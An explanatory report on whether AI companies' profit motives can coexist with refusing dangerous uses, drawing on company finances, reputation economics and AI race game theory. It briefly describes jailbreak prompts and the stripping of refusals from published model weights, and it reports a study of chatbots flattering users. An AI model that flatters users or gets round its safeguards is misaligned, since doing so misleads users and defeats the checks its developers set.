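# Can AI companies' commercial incentives be reconciled with restraint on dangerous uses?

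## What counts as restraint, and what does it cost a company?

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and sell access to them for work such as writing software, answering questions and analysing documents. The same models can help a criminal break into a computer network or a state watch its citizens, and the companies say they will refuse some of that business. Restraint is a company's choice not to sell, release, build or permit something profitable because it could cause serious harm. Turning away business a company could never have won does not count, because the company gives up nothing.

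The choice rests with companies largely because of how the technology developed. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from a Washington security policy think tank, contrasts AI with nuclear power. The US government first developed nuclear technology through the Manhattan Project, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the way for private power plants a decade later. Commercial firms have developed AI while researchers are still finding out what it can do. Developers build in safeguards against misuse, but CNAS notes that these are discretionary.

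### The companies and what they sell

AI companies can earn money from businesses, consumers and governments, or by using their own models, for instance to target advertisements better. Six companies come up repeatedly in the debate over restraint, and they rely on these sources of income to very different degrees.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells mainly to businesses. About 80% of its revenue comes from enterprise clients, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI grew by selling ChatGPT subscriptions to consumers, but business customers' share of its revenue rose above half in the third quarter of 2026, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026).

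Alphabet owns Google, which makes the Gemini models. In the same quarter, Google's search business, which depends on advertising, brought in $63.4 billion of Alphabet's $127.6 billion in revenue, and Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI services, brought in another $30.7 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its money from advertising. Microsoft sells software subscriptions and cloud computing, and OpenAI alone has committed to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

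Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. xAI earns money from subscriptions and from advertising on the social network X. According to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*, SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, though either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic also has large computing contracts with Google and Microsoft, so it buys from three of its competitors.

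### Four forms of restraint

A company can sell a model but forbid customers from putting it to particular uses. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

Restricted access means offering a model only to selected or vetted users. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of "zero-day" flaws (software weaknesses that the makers do not yet know about), and it withheld the model from the public.

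A company can also delay training or release until it has adequate safeguards. Anthropic makes a promise of this kind in its safety framework, but it narrowed the promise in February 2026 and now commits to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead over its rivals.

Lastly, a company can decline to sell a product feature. The maker of an image generator might leave out the ability to turn a photograph of a real person into a sexual image, although some users would pay for it. The company does not have to turn anyone away, because the product cannot make such images or makes them badly.

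### Which uses count as dangerous

Six kinds of use come up repeatedly: weapons, mass surveillance, cyberattacks, biological weapons, sexualised images of real people, and chatbots that harm vulnerable users. People disagree about each for different reasons.

Almost everyone agrees that AI companies shouldn't help anyone make biological weapons, which an international treaty bans. People disagree about which related questions a model should refuse, because a question about how a virus spreads may come from a vaccine researcher. The problem is worse for cyberattacks. Someone looking for software flaws to fix does nearly all the same work as someone looking for flaws to exploit, so a model that refuses to help attackers will often refuse to help defenders too.

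The dispute over weapons and surveillance is about who has the authority to set limits. Armies and intelligence services use both lawfully, and many people think the decision belongs to an elected government rather than a supplier. Others answer that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. Whether a capability counts as a danger or an asset can also depend on whose army has it. CNAS, for example, counts support for an adversary's military operations as misuse of AI, but treats an American lead in the technology as a national interest.

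Sexualised images have an identifiable victim, and people mostly argue about how much blame the toolmaker shares with the user. Chatbot harm to vulnerable people differs from the other dangers on the list because it can happen without misuse. Hours of ordinary conversation may harm a lonely teenager or a person in a mental health crisis. Some people want firm limits on what a chatbot may do in such a conversation, while others object that limits strict enough to protect a child would treat every adult like a child. Consumers also struggle to judge the risk before they buy, which is one reason CNAS expects weaker demand for safety from them than from businesses or governments.

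### Where a limit sits and who can change it

The most visible limits are in a company's usage policy, its published rules on what customers may do with its models. The company can change these rules whenever it likes, and they bind customers only as far as it can detect breaches and is willing to cut off customers over them.

Large customers, especially governments, negotiate contracts whose terms can add to the usage policy or override it. Neither side can change a signed contract alone. An "all lawful uses" clause lets a government buyer use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits from the seller. The permitted uses then change whenever the law changes or the government's lawyers reinterpret it.

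Filters are software that a company runs around a model to check requests and answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed sensitive cybersecurity requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. A company can tighten or loosen a filter overnight, and outsiders may never find out.

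Companies build some limits into the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests. Changing these limits takes further training, but users can sometimes get around them with a "jailbreak", a prompt written to defeat the safeguards. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with enough skill can remove the refusals altogether, and the company cannot restore them.

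A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger. The other limits depend partly on this framework, since the test results help decide whether the company sells a model and with which filters. The company can amend its framework, and some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes a safeguard depend on what rival companies do.

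In four of these five places, the company that would profit from a looser limit can loosen it without anyone else's consent. That decision therefore depends on the company's directors and on whoever elects them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, a body of financially disinterested trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the company's board.

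### The size of the commercial pressure

The table shows the finances of three of the companies in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's results from its amended prospectus. OpenAI is private and publishes no accounts, so its results come from press reports gathered in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Both companies' long-term commitments come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026), a newsletter's tally of contracts and filings. Alphabet's figures come from its quarterly filing, as reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

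| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Alphabet (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | $127.6 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | about twelvefold | almost threefold | 25% |
| Operating result | loss of $0.6 billion | loss of $10.9 billion (adjusted) | profit of $40.6 billion |
| Long-term commitments | $900.9 billion in total spending | $730.4 billion in computing contracts | $1.08 trillion in total |

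The columns are not strictly comparable. Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, and the three totals on the bottom row cover different kinds of spending. The gap between the top and bottom rows still matters most for the two younger companies. Anthropic's commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. About half of that total is rent on data centres whose leases had not yet begun at the end of September, and Anthropic could still get out of some of those. But AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of its computing contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft under which Anthropic pays whether or not it uses the computers. Anthropic would still owe that money if it paused its work for safety reasons.

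OpenAI depends more on investors' patience. In a July 2026 presentation, it planned to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure and burn through $278 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The plan assumes that annual revenue will rise from roughly $36 billion to $350 billion. At the end of November, annualized revenue was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier, and revenue for the quarter was nearly 20% below the company's projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion at the time.

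Alphabet has by far the most financial room, but it still spent $51.4 billion on buildings and equipment in the quarter, more than its operations brought in. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that this left free cash flow at minus $9.1 billion. Alphabet sold shares and borrowed to help cover its spending.

On these figures, delay looks the most expensive of the four forms of restraint. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less. If that share held in the third quarter, those models earned the company more than $13 billion in three months. A six-month delay would put some of that revenue at risk, because although many customers would keep paying for the older model, some would leave for a rival with a newer one. OpenAI's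 recovery in the autumn, which came just as Anthropic's growth slowed, hints at how quickly customers move. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a push into AI agents.

Refusing a single use costs a company much less, at least in direct revenue. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* reported that it raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19. It could therefore survive losing almost any one customer. The customer's response may do greater harm. The Defense Department answered Anthropic's refusal by designating it a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from specified government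 work. The listing also brings shareholders who will review Anthropic's results every quarter, and The Next Web argues that such scrutiny has historically pushed technology firms towards growth at any cost.

The cost of leaving out a risky product feature depends on how the company makes money. A company that sells mostly to other businesses loses little by leaving out a risky consumer feature, but one that depends on advertising or the number of daily users cuts into its main source of income.

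### Four tests

Companies describe many of their decisions as responsible, but they would have made some of them anyway for ordinary commercial reasons. Four questions help distinguish those decisions from restraint.

1. What did the company give up? The answer may be revenue, users, a lead over rivals or a government's goodwill. A refusal that cost almost nothing is weak evidence of how the company will behave when a great deal is at stake.

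2. Would law or technical limits have forced the same choice? A company that forbids what is already a crime is complying with the law. One that offers a new model to only a few customers may be short of computing power, or may not yet have made the model reliable enough to sell widely. Motives are often mixed, and the company has every reason to mention only the creditable one.

3. Did the limit hold under pressure? Until a customer threatens to leave or a rival pulls ahead, a written rule has not been tested. The evidence to look for is the wording before and after the pressure came, and whether the company enforced it.

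4. Did a rival supply the refused thing? This is substitution, and it can happen fast. Hours after the Defense Department's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, though it says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. Where a rival steps in on looser terms, the company that refused has borne a real cost and the public may be no safer. Where the replacement is slower, weaker or comes with limits of its own, the refusal has bought something, and how much depends on the marginal risk, the risk that one more model adds to what other companies' models already make possible.

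## Why might a profit-seeking company refuse a dangerous use?

A company that refuses a dangerous sale immediately loses the revenue. It may still be better off financially if accepting would later have driven away other customers, staff or investors. People who think restraint is good business rely on this trade-off, so they don't have to assume that anyone running an AI company is public-spirited.

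### How a reputation keeps a seller honest

One reason comes from an economic model that predates AI companies. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a seller will keep a promise that no court enforces. They assumed that managers want only to get richer and "place no value on honesty per se". Buyers in their model cannot check quality before they pay, but they find out afterwards and tell everyone else. A seller who passes off bad goods as good ones makes a large profit once, and then nobody trusts its promises again.

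Klein and Leffler showed that the threat of losing customers isn't enough by itself to keep sellers honest. If competition has pushed the price down to what it costs to make a good product, honest sellers earn nothing beyond their costs, so a cheat has nothing to lose when customers leave. Every seller would cheat, buyers would expect it, and nobody would pay for high quality. Sellers stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost to give them a steady profit that they would lose by cheating. The idea is old. Klein and Leffler quote Adam Smith's remark that goldsmiths earn high wages because customers trust them with precious metals.

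The profit needed to keep a seller honest depends on how heavily the seller discounts the future, which economists express as a discount rate. At a rate of 10%, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today. Under Klein and Leffler's formula, a seller with a 5% discount rate will cheat only if one period of cheating earns more than 21 times as much as one period of honest trade. At a 50% rate, the threshold falls to three times as much.

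Klein and Leffler add that a seller has more to lose if it has spent money on things worthless to anyone else, such as advertising its own name. AI companies' largest investments only partly fit this. A company that loses its customers' trust cannot easily recover what it spent on its brand, but it can rent its data centres to a rival, as SpaceX already rents its own to Anthropic.

### When refusing a dangerous use pays

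An AI company that accepts a dangerous contract is in much the same position as the cheating seller. It earns money now and risks the trust that its later sales depend on. Unlike the seller in the model, though, it may get away with it, so the calculation also needs a probability. Four quantities matter:

- *G* is the profit from the risky use.
- *q* is the chance that the risky use costs the company its reputation.
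- *R* is the profit the company would then lose every year.
- *r* is the discount rate.

A dollar due in one year is worth 1/(1 + *r*) today, a dollar due in two years is worth 1/(1 + *r*)², and so on. If the company loses *R* every year from next year onwards, the whole series adds up to *R* / *r*. The loss happens only with probability *q*, so the expected loss is *q* × *R* / *r*. The company does better by refusing when

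*G* < *q* × *R* / *r*

A hypothetical contract would bring in $100 million but carry a 5% chance of destroying a reputation that earns the company $1 billion a year. The table shows how the contract's expected value to the company changes with the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Value today of the lost profits | Expected loss from accepting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $500 million | Refuse |
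| 25% | $4 billion | $200 million | Refuse |
| 50% | $2 billion | $100 million | No difference |
| 100% | $1 billion | $50 million | Accept |

At ordinary discount rates, refusal is clearly the more profitable choice, even for a company that considers only its finances. Few established businesses discount the future as heavily as the bottom two rows assume, so why would an AI company do so?

A good reputation is a long-term asset, so it is worth less to a company that may not survive. Suppose the company in the example has a discount rate of 10%, but also thinks that each year there is a 27% chance that a rival will overtake it and wipe out its profits. A dollar of next year's profit is then worth only about 66 cents today, almost the same as at a discount rate of 50%. Anthropic's prospectus describes something like this race. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the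 company plans to have its models help build their successors, and says it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this.

The financial case for refusing is also weaker when the profits that a good reputation would protect are some years off, as they are for OpenAI, which is still making heavy losses. If the $1 billion a year in the example started five years later, the expected loss from accepting the contract would be about $310 million at a discount rate of 10%, so refusing would still be more profitable. At 30%, the delay would cut the expected loss from $167 million to $45 million, making the contract worth taking.

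### Business customers

A company's strongest commercial reason for restraint is to keep its business customers. They buy repeatedly, in large amounts, and often build their own products on the model. By mid-2026, more than 1,000 companies were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. A bank that runs its customer service on a model is responsible for what the model tells people, and it will suffer if a scandal or court order suddenly cuts off its access.

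Business customers could make safety profitable even for a supplier that faces no lawsuits or direct loss of reputation if something goes wrong. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models such a supplier, which sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. The supplier chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm then decides whether to pay for further safety work of its own, and finally the firms compete for customers. The supplier has a reason to spend on safety because unsafe behaviour costs the firms money, and they will pay the supplier to reduce it.

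Business customers may be unable to tell which AI suppliers are careful, and if so they have no reason to pay those suppliers more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for the most advanced AI, reports a common view that business customers find AI systems extremely difficult to evaluate. The systems are complex and change quickly, and their makers disclose little about the training data.

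Restraint can also make a supplier less predictable for its customers. They want next month's model to still do what this month's does, but a supplier that tightens its filters overnight to block attackers may break a security firm's legitimate product.

### Staff, courts and regulators

Restraint may help a company hire and keep researchers. Few people can build the most advanced models, and those who can are able to choose where they work. They are also more likely than customers to notice carelessness, because they can see when the company skips a test or managers ignore a warning. Losing them can also create a competitor. Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to *Two Anthropics*, an essay on the company's strategy. Five years later Anthropic reported higher quarterly revenue than OpenAI, although the two count their sales differently.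 But employees who own shares gain from growth, and some will accept a contract they dislike if it makes them richer.

Liability works differently because it can protect people who never bought anything from the company. If a court makes an AI company pay the victims of an attack that its model helped to carry out, harm to strangers becomes a cost to the company. Insurance brings that cost forward, because an insurer that charges careless companies more makes them pay this year for an accident that may be ten years away. This matters a good deal to a company that heavily discounts the future. These incentives depend on the law, however, and CNAS wants legislators to settle in advance who is liable for what. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* leaves the supplier's liability out of its model because blame is hard to assign when a supplier does not fully control what customers do with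 its AI.

A company that acts early may also influence the rules that governments write later. If regulators adopt a safeguard that the company already has, its rivals must pay to catch up. Restraint might also prevent the kind of accident that brings much harsher rules for everyone. This part of the case depends on whether governments actually regulate. CNAS cites a poll in which 57% of Americans thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, but it also points out that Americans have disliked social media companies for years and little new regulation has followed.

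### The "race to the top"

Anthropic was founded on a more ambitious version of the argument, which *Two Anthropics* splits into two claims. The first is that powerful AI is coming whether or not safety-minded companies help build it, so they should be among the leaders. The second is that a leading company that competes on safety will lead its rivals to do the same, in a "race to the top".

The second claim fits the reputation model quite well. Suppose one company adopts a safeguard and keeps its customers. Its rivals can no longer tell their customers that the safeguard is impractical. Buyers start to ask for it, job applicants mention it in interviews, and a company without it looks careless. In the formula, the leader has raised *q* for everyone else. The leader wanted the others to copy the safeguard, even though it loses its advantage once they do.

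Rivals have since published safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. *Two Anthropics* argues that this does not prove Anthropic caused the change, because all the companies faced similar pressure from regulators and might have written similar documents anyway. Better evidence would be a rival adopting an expensive safeguard before any government asked for it, and keeping it after Anthropic loosened its own.

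The two claims are also in tension. A company can lead only if it has the newest models and enough revenue to pay for them, so it has to join the race that makes a reputation worth less. If it stays out, its rivals will have little reason to copy it, however careful it is.

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic calls its status as a public benefit corporation consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the company plays down how much it would give up for safety in the rest of the document because it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If he is right, Anthropic may doubt that costly restraint impresses investors.

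### What buyers will pay for

The reputation argument holds only if buyers reward safety with their money. There is little direct evidence of how much they would pay for a company to refuse dangerous uses, but a dispute over data retention and two consumer studies provide closely related evidence.

The dispute was over the records Anthropic keeps of what customers do with its models. Many businesses want "zero data retention", meaning the supplier keeps no copy of their requests or the model's answers. A bank has obvious reasons to want this, but a supplier with no records has trouble spotting an attacker who spreads a crime over many innocent-looking requests. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise worked out with more than 100 customers. The records go into cloud storage that the customer controls, and Anthropic's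 misuse detection uses them from there.

Some of the misuse that Anthropic wants to catch involves criminals using passwords stolen from its own business customers. Many of those customers still wanted the records gone, even though they would benefit from the monitoring. Anthropic gave them much of what they asked for. It promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, two of its most capable models, until its new system was ready, and that system was not due to start rolling out until later in the autumn. Anthropic did not give up all its safeguards, because filters that check each request as it arrives can work without stored records. But Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention problem among the likely reasons for Anthropic's weak third quarter, alongside unpopular models and a strong competitor from OpenAI. If he is right, the safeguard reduced Anthropic's sales to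 the customers who are supposed to value safety most.

Consumers also put a price on privacy. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each person chose six times between two imaginary subscriptions, or neither. The subscriptions differed in price and in whether people reviewed the conversations, the company trained its models on them, or the answers contained sponsored content. Zou calculated from these choices that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, more than they would pay to avoid either model training or sponsored content.

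None of the imaginary companies refused dangerous uses, so the experiment could not measure what refusal is worth. The $11.20 figure may even weaken the commercial case for some safeguards, because a company sometimes needs a person to read a suspicious conversation to tell whether the user is writing a novel or planning a poisoning.

The same survey asked people which assistants they trusted. Among the 592 who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% put Claude higher. Yet ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for only 7%. Claude was among the three most trusted assistants for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who had heard of it and did not use it. Among non-users, the equivalent figures were 54% for ChatGPT and 60% for Gemini. Zou concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, but it may also be that people who already trusted Claude were the ones who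 signed up. Either way, Anthropic's careful image had not won over most potential users. Many people downloaded Claude after the Pentagon dispute in March 2026, but the downloads were free, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would pay.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) studied a different safety problem, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Participants used a chatbot without knowing its model or instructions, then said whether they would want the same one for a future task. Some of them got their choice, so they had a reason to answer honestly. People given a more flattering version were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again than people given the ordinary one. They also rated it slightly less useful and enjoyable.

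This is mildly good news for restraint, since a company would gain nothing by making its chatbot more flattering. But users wouldn't necessarily pay for less flattery. The paper suggests that companies may already have adjusted their models to the amount of flattery users like, which may differ from the amount that is good for them.

### Where the argument fails

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers punish a firm that cheats because it has hurt them, but many of the worst uses of AI hurt people who aren't the company's customers. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital may never have been a customer of the developer, and the developer's actual customers may be satisfied and see no reason to leave. The firms in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* likewise pay for safety only to cut their own costs. A company's reputation therefore protects people who aren't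 its customers only if its customers care about them or a court intervenes.

Reputation also fails to restrain a company when nobody can trace the harm back to it. In the invented example, with a discount rate of 10%, refusal stops being profitable once the chance of losing the reputation falls below 1%. For many AI harms, the chance could be that low. An attacker may use several companies' models and leave no sign of which one helped. A chatbot may reinforce a lonely user's delusions so gradually that neither the user nor the family connects the delusions to the chatbot. Companies also use their most capable models internally, where no customer is watching.

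Even when people know that AI caused the harm, they may blame the whole industry. Klein and Leffler note in a footnote that if buyers cannot tell which firm made a bad product, every firm loses sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies this idea to AI. Customers learn about an industry's reputation more easily than about the quality of one product. A careless company can therefore benefit from its competitors' good behaviour, while careful companies pay for precautions and still share the blame.

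The reputation argument is weakest for the disasters that AI companies say worry them most, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does. Suppose the company in the example is worth $10 billion, and a new model would earn it $100 million but has a 0.5% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to the world is $5 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $50 million, so releasing the model is profitable. Insurance cannot fully cover the difference. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident (reported in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

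Finally, some buyers want the dangerous use, so refusal can damage a company's reputation as well as protect it. An army that asks for a model without limits feels cheated when the supplier says no, just as other customers feel cheated by shoddy goods. Nolan reports that, according to the prospectus, the dispute with the Defense Department could do Anthropic "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and other customers might delay buying, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. The formula has to include this risk too. If accepting the $100 million contract carries a 5% chance of losing $1 billion a year, and refusing it carries a 4% chance of the same loss, refusal reduces the chance of that loss by only one percentage point. At a discount rate of 10%, that reduction is worth $100 million, the same amount as the contract.

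## Why might competition wear restraint down?

In the formula *G* < *q* × *R* / *r*, a company decides on its own, and rivals matter only as a reason to discount the future. But what the company loses by refusing, and how much good the refusal does, also depend on what rivals do next. They may take the sale, the market, the investors, or the company's influence over how everyone else behaves.

### What a cautious company can lose

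When a competitor will take the business a company turns down, as OpenAI did when it made its deal with the Pentagon, both the moral and the commercial case for refusing are weaker. A manager who would give up revenue to prevent an attack has much less reason to do so if the revenue would go to a competitor and the attack could still happen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the scientific evidence, warns that a company that delays can also lose its place in the market. It is less clear whether the company could win back the customers it lost. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) write in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the first company to arrive can secure scarce chips, data and researchers, as well as users who find it a nuisance to switch. They add that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and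 that some economists think this advantage is often larger. If those economists are right about AI, companies have less reason to rush.

Contrary to the reputation argument, careless companies don't always fall behind. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to a book on AI risk, gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, yet both companies are still giants. These cases show that the market penalty for carelessness can fall well short of ruin, though two examples can't show that carelessness is profitable on average.

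Restraint may drive away investors before it drives away customers. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) counted the profit motive among the obstacles to slowing down, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that loses investors can buy fewer chips, which makes its next model weaker and the following round of fundraising harder. Companies can resist this pressure. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, though it could still raise money privately.

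Finally, a company that falls behind may lose its influence over safety, because its rivals stop copying its safeguards and its researchers no longer have the newest models to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, whereas those of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much. The worry about losing influence can move employees who care little about profit, and it can justify almost any compromise that keeps the company near the front.

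### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

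A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In a commercial race, *e* would be high if the winner took most of the market and low if the runner-up could still make a good profit.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader picks a safety level *s*, and the follower has two options:

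- It can stay behind. The leader then succeeds with probability *s*, so the follower expects *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then wins, and expects about *s* − *d*.

The follower stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d* / *e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses

*s* = *d* / *e*

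or total safety if *d* is larger than *e*. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, the leader sets its safety at 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. To overtake, the follower would have to drop its safety to 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of 0.3. It gets the same payoff by staying behind (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3). If *e* rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. The leader has to give up more safety to stay ahead because the follower minds losing more, even though neither team has become less capable or more reckless by temperament.

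Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when capabilities vary at random. The table shows the results of their formulas for teams whose capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, with *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
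| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, adding teams makes the top two likely to be closer together, and a leader with a small lead can take few precautions without risking it. Information can also increase the danger, because a leader that knows a rival is just behind will cut its precautions, while one with no information about capabilities has no particular reason to. But when each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters far more to winning than risk-taking does, adding teams reduces the danger because the winner is unlikely to be a weak team that took large risks to catch up.

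The race in this model happens once and has one winner, while AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely. Still, experiments with repeated races find a similar pressure. In the version that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, a safe move takes a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but each unsafe move raises the chance of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in this type of race chose the unsafe move more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and their attitudes to risk alone could not explain the pattern. The participants were not running companies, but the result suggests that a company is most likely to break a safety promise when it is behind.

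### Can rivals hold back together?

Whether two companies can both show restraint depends heavily on how much each would gain by racing while the other holds back. That gain is large in the first table. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Company A does better by racing whatever Company B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each, although each could have had 3 if both had held back.

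The second table changes only the payoff from racing alone, which falls from 4 to 2. A company might get less from racing alone because customers punish it, a court fines it, or its own haste makes an accident likely.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to hold back if B does, and to race if B races, so its choice depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. A therefore holds back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 3*p* + 1, which is always more than 3*p*, so A races however much it trusts B.

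AI companies usually talk as if they were in an assurance game. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Experts explained that no company can credibly slow down alone (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). When Amodei proposed a slower pace in September, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favourably.

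These statements are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everyone else to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Amodei, made the proposal, and a slowdown that preserves the current order benefits whoever is ahead. The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. That could expose embarrassing failures, but it gives up much less of a lead than slowing down, which Amodei's plan leaves to coordination between companies and governments.

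Askell and colleagues argue that companies aren't stuck with the payoffs they start from. They identify five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the tables:

- more trust that the other side will hold back (a higher *p*)
- a larger gain from holding back together (the 3)
- a smaller loss from holding back alone (the 0)
- a smaller gain from racing alone (the 4 or the 2)
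- a worse result when everyone races (the 1)

They use this to explain why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. Repeated competition also helps, because a company that will face the same rivals next year can reward their restraint and retaliate if they cheat. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game.

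Very fast progress would undo some of this. If one company could pull far ahead in a few months, its rivals might never get the chance to retaliate, and Askell and colleagues accept that the race would then be more like a game played once. Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If he is right, cooperation is getting harder while the companies say they want it.

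### What newer models add

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company chooses how fast to develop its AI and can change that speed at any time. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. Whenever the more capable company's AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

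Whether companies race or show restraint depends on how large the risk is. When it is low, both companies race. When it is high, a company ahead of its rival eventually pauses in its own interest, and racing forever is no longer stable. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, as in the assurance game, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Restraint is easier to sustain if safety research moves faster or companies give the future more weight.

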